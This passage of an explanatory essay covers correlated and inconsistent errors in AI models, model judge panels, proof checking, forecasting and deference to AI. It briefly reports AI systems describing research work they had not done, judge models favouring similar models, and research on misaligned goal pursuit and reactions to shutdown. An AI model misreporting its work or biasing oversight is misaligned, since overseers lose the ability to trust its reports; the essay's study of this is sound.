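As with the bathroom scale, the average squared error of a model's repeated estimates splits into squared bias and variance. The same split works for multiple-choice answers if each option counts as 1 when the model picks it and 0 when it does not. Suppose option A is correct, and a model picks A in half its attempts and B in the other half. A right answer has a squared error of 0, and a wrong one has a squared error of 2, because it is off by 1 on both A and B. The average squared error is therefore 1. The model's average answer is half A and half B, so its squared bias is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is variance.

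Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

The score is 0.5 in the example. A model that always picks B scores 0, because its error is completely consistent. A model that picks the correct answer, A, 90% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over three wrong options scores 0.93. The main results use a related formula for probabilities, but the squared version gave similar results.

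The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were all reasoning models available in mid-2025. The models answered questions about graduate-level science, general knowledge and AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. They also fixed bugs in real software. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

On every kind of task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Raising the limit on reasoning had a smaller, opposite effect, making errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

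Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate on all questions, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones.

When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as the theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. An average of 32 answers would have only about 3% of the variance of a single answer. But averaging works only for tasks that a model can repeat, which rules out actions such as sending a payment.

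### Accidents or the wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still expect trouble from systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal, and think their results make that problem relatively more important.

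In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the LessWrong forum, the user RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a proportion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million would score almost 1, but that would not show it was incapable of pursuing a harmful goal. RobertM also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. For example, the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models grew more consistent with size in four of five groups of questions.

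A co-author of the study accepted part of this in a reply to the post. The team had revised its own blog post to clarify that the measure describes the makeup of errors, not their number. But the co-author defended the main inference, that a model's departures from its training are less likely to add up to something dangerous if they differ between copies and over time than if they all go in the same direction.

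That reply is reasonable, but most of the study's evidence comes from questions with known answers, which reveal more about reasoning errors than about a future system's goals. Consistent errors in chemistry don't show that a model is pursuing a goal, and a model with a hidden goal could still answer every chemistry question correctly.

The finding about longer reasoning may have less to do with models than it seems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a short plausible argument can often support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. If so, answers reached through longer reasoning would vary more, whether a person or a model did the reasoning. The critique does not dispute that longer reasoning gives more varied answers, and for someone deciding whether to ask a model again, that matters more than the cause.

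### Models that repeat their mistakes

On other tasks, asking the same model repeatedly barely reduces error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on rough estimates of quantities, such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago. With errors measured in powers of ten, about 91% of the variation came from error common to all of a model's attempts at a question. Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers to each question had been scattered around the truth.

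Discussion did not help much either. After copies of a model spent three rounds reading one another's answers and revising their own, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93%, but the error they shared had hardly changed.

Part of the shared error was predictable. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which shifted their answers towards a few million. But this pattern explained only about 17% of the shared error, so correcting for it would remove only a small part of the error.

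A model's agreement with itself can therefore be a poor guide to whether it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which 53 people collected 50 model answers to each of their questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was still some evidence of correctness. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Both models date from 2025, so little can be inferred about current models from the exact rates.

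### Three judges

A second opinion should help more if it comes from a different model, but only to the extent that the models err independently. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each judge is right 90% of the time, and the majority decides. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and the extra two judges add nothing. If they are all right or all wrong together half the time, as if they had learned from the same textbook, and err independently the other half, the majority is wrong in 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 6.4% of cases.

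Sharing does even more damage to the value of a unanimous verdict.

| How the judges err | Majority is wrong | Unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| One shared draw half the time | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

A unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 730 times if the judges err independently, but about once in 17 if, half the time, they are all right or all wrong together.

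Real judges' errors can be at least this correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three models come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on about 1.8% of pairs, but it was wrong on 6.7%. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.5 in the imaginary shared-draw case. On a separate set of 300 safety pairs, the majority was right 68% of the time, less than the judges' average of 71%.

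### Whether more accurate models share more mistakes

Five smaller open models in the same experiment averaged 66% accuracy on the 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was only 0.20. Two 2025 studies of far more models had already found that accurate models make more similar mistakes. A study must correct for accuracy to show this, because two good models often agree simply by both being right. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

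Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On questions with four options, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 81.3%, of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

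The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to arise merely because good models fail only on hard questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) corrects for accuracy more simply, by looking only at questions both models got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

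Random picking is a low standard of comparison, because good exam questions have tempting wrong answers that would attract even two people who had never met. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Their 38 models still failed together more often than this predicted. Some of the excess is probably due to questions that are hard for everyone, because the estimate does not correct for difficulty. But the excess was about half as large between models whose writing shared the fewest patterns as between those whose writing shared the most. Shared difficulty alone would not obviously produce that difference.

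*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises every well-informed forecaster gives all of them an error in the same direction. Nobody has established what causes the rest. The paper suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human approval, and similar network designs. Hossain and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning was a cause by using it to train three small models. The models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this kind of training alone does not explain the pattern.

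Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking each other's work, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

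### What larger panels add

Adding more models gives diminishing returns. If *N* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average error varies as much as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

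When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli replicated the result on two other sets of questions. The models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, compared with between 4.0 and 5.8 for people.

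*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not reveal which one.

| Panel and questions | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, relations between sentences (Kohli) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
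| Nine models, second set of the same kind (Kohli) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Nine models, choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model only after marking the answers. Someone who does not know which model is best might still benefit from taking a vote.

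A patient who asks a second AI system about a scan could get the same wrong answer. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current AI systems 32 real medical cases, which doctors had chosen because each contained something easy to miss. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Difficulty explains much of the overlap, since the systems failed 79% of the time overall. If their failures had been independent and all the cases equally hard, all seven would still have failed about six cases together (0.79⁷ × 32).

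Agreement between models remains useful when they share few errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between four models could identify correct reasoning better than programs trained to score each step. But agreement could not expose errors that all four models made for the same reason. In one chemistry problem, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

Mixing strong and weak models can make a panel's errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small models were much less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own, at 93.3%.

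### How a model can be inconsistent and still share its mistakes

Variation between attempts and similarity between models are separate properties, so both can be high. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. One model picks A in 40% of its attempts, B in 45% and C in 15%. Another picks A in 35%, B in 50% and D in 15%. Two attempts by the first model disagree 61.5% of the time. But if each model answers a thousand times and reports its most common answer, both will almost certainly report B. Repeating the question removes the random variation but not the error the models share. It also makes the first model less accurate on this question, because a single attempt had a 40% chance of being right.

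For numerical estimates, the error can be split into three parts. One part is shared by all the models, another belongs to each model separately, and the rest is noise that changes with every attempt. If the last two are independent and average zero, then *M* models answering *k* times each have an expected squared error of

shared² + own/*M* + noise/(*M* × *k*)

Here "own" is the variance between models and "noise" is the variance between attempts. If the three terms for a single answer are 4, 3 and 9, the total is 16. Asking one model 25 times reduces the total to 4 + 3 + 0.36 = 7.36. Asking five models five times each also gives 25 answers, but reduces the total to 4 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 4.96. Adding more models or attempts cannot bring the total below 4.

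The size of each part depends on the task, which helps explain why the studies of single models differ. Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models on problems with many steps, where a different early choice can change the answer. They also changed the worked examples before each science and general knowledge question, which adds variation. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested mostly small models, with extended thinking switched off, on quantities that the models either roughly knew or didn't know.

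The three parts also differ in how easy they are to measure. Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals its noise, even if nobody knows the right answer, and comparing models shows how much they differ. But neither method can detect an error that all the models share, just as comparing scales that all read four pounds low would not show that they were wrong. Measuring a shared error requires an outside reference, such as a laboratory result, an official record or a set of questions with known answers.

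## Judgement where answers cannot be checked

In mathematics, a computer can check a new answer, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The result was 17 million lines of computer code, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted publishing the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the proof is extremely likely to be correct but that no human understands it yet.

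### What a proof checker guarantees

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which every step is explicit. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

Lean's users certified the proof the day after its release, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two programs confirmed that the theorem the code proves exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Experts had already examined that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

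Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why using one program to check another is not circular, even though Lean itself has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel also applies rigid rules, while Claude works statistically, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Panels of language models often lack this independence.

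A proof checker such as Lean guarantees only the statement someone wrote down. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept a proof of the mistyped statement, which is true and easy to prove, but Goldbach's conjecture will remain unproved.

The code and the claim differ often enough to matter. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, advises readers to run tests before they rely on AI-written code. According to the post's count, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a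 conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything. Similarly, two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues excluded from their study of open conjectures were correct only because the written question left out a condition.

A proof checker cannot settle whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Checking this was a small task for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had long agreed on what the conjecture means. In ethics or long-range policy, it can take most of the effort. People who ask which of two policies is fairer often disagree about what "fairer" means, and they have no agreed axioms from which a program could check the answer.

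### When experience produces good judgement

People have the same difficulty with human experts, whose judgement they often have to accept without checking. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces trustworthy intuition only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions develops only under specifiable conditions like these.

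Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. A stock trader may have as many years of practice but has few cues to learn from, because share prices already reflect public information.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm it but did not wash his hands, so he infected them himself and his predictions kept coming true.

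Real expertise may cover only part of a job. Auditors can be good at judging unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Experts cannot tell from their own confidence where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an opinion by how predictable its subject is and how much chance the expert has had to learn it.

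Philip Tetlock's 2005 study found that highly educated political experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, since large historical events depend on too many accidents to be predictable. For example, the twentieth century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, but nobody can say how.

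People can learn to forecast politics to some extent, at least over periods short enough for them to find out how they did. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that the best forecasters, known as "superforecasters", could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

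### What AI training can teach

The same two conditions suggest where training should give an AI good judgement. A model learning mathematics or programming can attempt a huge number of problems, and a program can mark each attempt immediately. But no program can mark an essay on how much weight to give people who will live in 500 years. Developers can train on the approval of people or other models instead, but this rewards whatever convinces the judges. If the judges share a mistake, the model will keep getting feedback that confirms it, as the physician did.

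Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and an AI that reasons step by step might not need it. But a moral argument has to start from premises, and people usually judge by intuition whether those premises are plausible. A model whose every inference is valid can still reach a bad conclusion if one of its premises is wrong.

Programs can check only some of the work in scientific research. Inc. Russia reports that in a 2026 test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a scientific integrity check, usually because the system described work it had not done. More time did not produce better papers. GPT-6 Astra, the best system, took a median of 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did poorly.

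These results fit the idea that models learn to produce what looks like finished work when nothing checks the details, but the test did not examine the cause. The marking was also uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

### Forecasting

Forecasts are harder to check than answers in mathematics but easier to check than answers in ethics, because nobody can check a forecast until events settle it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

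| Season | AI team's average score per question | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The two teams' scores are now too close to show which team is better, but this does not show that they are equal. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so the professionals could still have had a real lead. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI. The score also depends heavily on which AI systems are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

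Other contests have had similar results. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 questions, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given an AI win a 15% chance, according to Scott Alexander's post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a stake in the result, but the institute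 acknowledges this weakness in the comparison and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also pointed out that AI did best on questions about regular series of data, while superforecasters had a clear lead on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. By July this objection was out of date, because an AI system ranked above the superforecasters on the prediction-market questions too.

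This success on market questions may reveal little about an AI's own judgement, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they received and none reliably beat it. Someone who copied the price would have done about as well as the best AI or the superforecasters. Most questions about policy or strategy have no such price.

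It is also unclear how much better than people any forecaster could be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of predictions of superintelligence, expect AI will never forecast events such as elections much better than trained people. They think chance causes most of the remaining error, so people are already close to the limit. The results so far fit this view, but they also fit a steady improvement in AI that happens to be passing the human level now. A few more years of scores should show which explanation is right.

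### From months to decades

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, while many policies take decades to work. If a forecaster gives events a 70% chance when the true figure is 60%, detecting the error takes about 100 independent forecasts. With that many, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points, which is half the size of the error. Two seasons of the Cup would provide enough questions. But 25-year forecasts made in 2026 could not be checked until 2051, when the AI that made them would be long out of date.

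Developers can avoid a long wait for outcomes by testing an AI on past events, using only information from before they happened. This gives the AI far more practice than any person could have. But it works only if the AI does not know the outcome, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, warns that later information often leaks in. It cites an experiment in which models that were told to pretend not to know an outcome did not forecast like models that really did not know it.

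Policy makers usually want to know what a decision would cause, and such predictions are harder to score than forecasts of what will happen. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of going bad this year and staying bad next year, and this year's election has no effect on it. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy goes bad and a 20% chance if it doesn't. An accurate forecaster would then give an 80% chance of a bad economy next year if the opposition wins, and 20% if it loses. Both forecasts are correct, but they would mislead a voter who took them to mean that an opposition win would harm the economy.

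Each real election happens only once, so nobody sees what the other result would have led to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Its researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see the effects of a decision. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some event occurred, than at ordinary ones. The experts Scott Alexander spoke to still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

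Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. One such miss is weak evidence, but forecasts have underestimated AI progress year after year. These may all be the same mistake repeated, since progress in one ability tends to come with progress in others. Or the usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened before may work badly in a field that changes this fast.

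Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters had not proved themselves on questions of this kind. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasts the first time they conflict with his view of the world. Without a record of AI forecasts on similar questions, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether he rejected these for good reasons or out of myside bias.

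### Philosophical competence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, has long worried that AI will speed up science and technology more than philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as a slow but general way to work on questions that have no established method. Its debates can go on indefinitely, with each argument answered by another. If nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning good, it is hard to train an AI to do it well or to tell whether the training worked.

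The imbalance matters because new technology raises philosophical questions and makes them urgent. A company might be able to run a billion copies of a program before anyone knows whether the program can suffer. If the company asked an AI with great scientific ability but poor philosophical judgement, it could get a fluent but mistaken answer and act on it at a scale no earlier generation could have reached.

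Many people expect reasoning ability to carry over from one field to another, and forecasting provides some evidence for this. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool because they seemed unable to produce new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that their solutions to open problems in mathematics have shown otherwise. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, using one of the leading general models mattered most to a forecasting system's results in the first four Metaculus tournaments. Simple systems built on such models finished in the top five, and good specialised software later improved results only about as much as nine months of progress in general models did. Much of the improvement in forecasting therefore came from general-purpose models.

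This is good evidence that skill can spread beyond tasks whose answers can be checked immediately. But we know it spread to forecasting only because we could compare the models' early and later forecasts with what happened. If it had not spread to ethics, the models' essays on ethics might look much the same.

Skill in mathematics should help with some parts of philosophy more than others. A model that is good at mathematics can probably show that three attractive moral principles contradict each other, find a counterexample to a definition, or notice a missing premise. People can check all of these results. There is much less reason to assume that this skill helps with deciding which of the three principles to give up.

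### Newcomb's problem as a test

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory (the study of rational choice), includes both kinds of task. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted they would take both.

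Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory recommends the choice with the best effects, which is taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the second box always adds $1,000. Philosophers have disagreed about the answer for more than fifty years.

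In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues tested language models on two kinds of question. Some have an agreed answer, such as what a particular theory recommends. Others ask what one should actually do, on which experts disagree. These problems are of practical importance for AI because a model that deals with a copy of itself can expect the copy to reason as it does.

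Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory more on the disputed ones. This could be because better reasoners see that the theory is right, or because the more capable models learned from similar text and similar human preferences. The correlation cannot show which. The dataset can measure whether a model understands the debate, but not whether its view is correct.

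Human philosophers do not set a very high standard. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that professional philosophers' answers to moral dilemmas shifted with the order and wording of the cases as much as other academics' answers did. Philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues did no better. Philosophers get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. An AI could therefore be unreliable in ethics and still be as good as the people it advises.

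### Proposals for wiser AI

In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson, Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argue that AI has become more intelligent without becoming correspondingly wise. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that exact analysis cannot solve. Some are rules of thumb, and others are forms of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. They think AI is especially weak at metacognition, and that better metacognition would make it more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

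Developers can use real feedback to train one part of a model's judgement, which is knowing when it is likely to be wrong. This is largely a matter of calibration, which they can score on any question with a known answer. But a model's calibration can vary greatly between tasks, so good scores on forecasts would not guarantee appropriate doubt about ethics.

Perspective-taking and humility are also easy to imitate. If raters reward answers that sound humble, a model may learn to add that reasonable people disagree, whatever the question. Researchers could look for more than imitation by repeating Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment on a model, changing the order of the moral cases in separate conversations to see whether its judgements change. A model whose judgements stayed the same would be less affected by order than many philosophers, but it could still be consistently wrong, just as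 a chess program can pass consistency checks and still be wrong.

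## When to defer to an AI's judgement

Someone who cannot check an AI's answer still has to decide whether to act on it. If the AI is right more often than they are, always accepting its answer is hard to improve on. People who sometimes overrule it because an answer looks odd usually make more mistakes as a result.

### When an override pays

Suppose a manager and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a supplier will deliver on time. The AI is right on 90 and the manager on 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on two. They disagree on the other 26, where the AI is right 18 times and the manager eight times. If the manager can override the AI, the number of correct final answers depends on which of those 26 the manager overrides.

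| Answers the manager overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| All 26 | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| 13 at random (on average) | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| 6, each for a particular reason | 4 | 2 | 92 |
| Only the 8 on which she is right | 8 | 0 | 98 |

A person gets more answers right by overriding an AI if, in the cases where she overrides it, she is right and the AI wrong more often than the reverse. When a question has more than two possible answers, both the person and the AI may be wrong, and overriding then doesn't change how many answers are right.

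The manager can therefore have good reason to override an AI that is better than she is in general, if she knows something it doesn't. She may have heard this morning that a supplier has gone bankrupt, which the AI has no way of knowing. Feeling sure is a much weaker reason, since the people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong also thought it was easy. She can test her reasons by recording every override and how it turned out. If she was right in only 15 of the last 50, she should override less, however convincing each case seemed at the time.

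All this assumes that wrongly accepting an AI's judgement is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If an AI identifies a wild mushroom as edible, and eating a poisonous one would be 99 times as bad as wasting a good one, it makes sense to throw the mushroom away when the chance of poison is above 1%. Someone can defer to the AI by believing that the mushroom is probably edible, and still sensibly decide not to eat it.

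### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they recognise an authority, meaning someone much better placed to know. On the preemption view, which draws on Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the authority's judgement replaces those reasons. A patient who thinks her rash is an allergy should simply believe a good dermatologist who tells her it is an infection.

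Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for deferring to an AI, which is based on track records. If an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its conclusions, and mixing in your own evidence risks making you less accurate.

Whether it does depends on how much of your own evidence you mix in. Take the earlier example in which the AI's estimates have a typical error of 1 and the person's a typical error of 3, with no bias and independent errors. If the person's estimate gets a weight of *w* and the AI's gets the rest, then

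mean squared error = 9*w*² + (1 − *w*)²

Averaging your estimate with the AI's gives a smaller error than the AI's own error of 1 if your estimate's weight is between 0 and 0.2, and a larger error if the weight is above 0.2. Equal weights give an error of 2.5. Ignoring your own view is therefore slightly worse than giving it a small weight, but much better than treating yourself as the AI's equal.

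Lange describes three objections to preemption and thinks that AI strengthens each one. One is that an authority may not have considered everything a less expert person knows. People may assume from an AI's impressive record that it has already taken their reasons into account, so the manager might never mention the bankruptcy.

Lange takes another objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, about people who trust the wrong authority. A cult member who has replaced all her own reasons with the leader's has no basis left for doubting him. A defender of preemption can answer that the leader was never a real authority, but the member has no way to tell. Lange worries that AI systems can also shape what their users read, and that they show no hesitation or accessible reasoning that might make users suspicious. Reasoning models have partly changed this by writing out their steps, although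 those steps do not always reveal what led to the answer.

The remaining objection to deferring is that people no longer know why they believe something. If a doctor drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI's unexplained diagnosis, she has a conclusion but nothing to support it, and she may be unable to say what symptom would show that it was wrong.

Lange therefore defends a total-evidence view, on which an AI's answer counts as a weighty reason alongside the user's other reasons. In practice, the user defers by default but holds back or reconsiders in any of four situations:

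- The question lies outside the area in which tests have shown the AI to be reliable.
- Evidence suggests that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

When none of the four situations arises, this rule gives the same answer as preemption. Unlike preemption, it requires users to keep thinking about the question themselves, because otherwise they would not notice when one of them arises.

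### Whether an AI can be an authority

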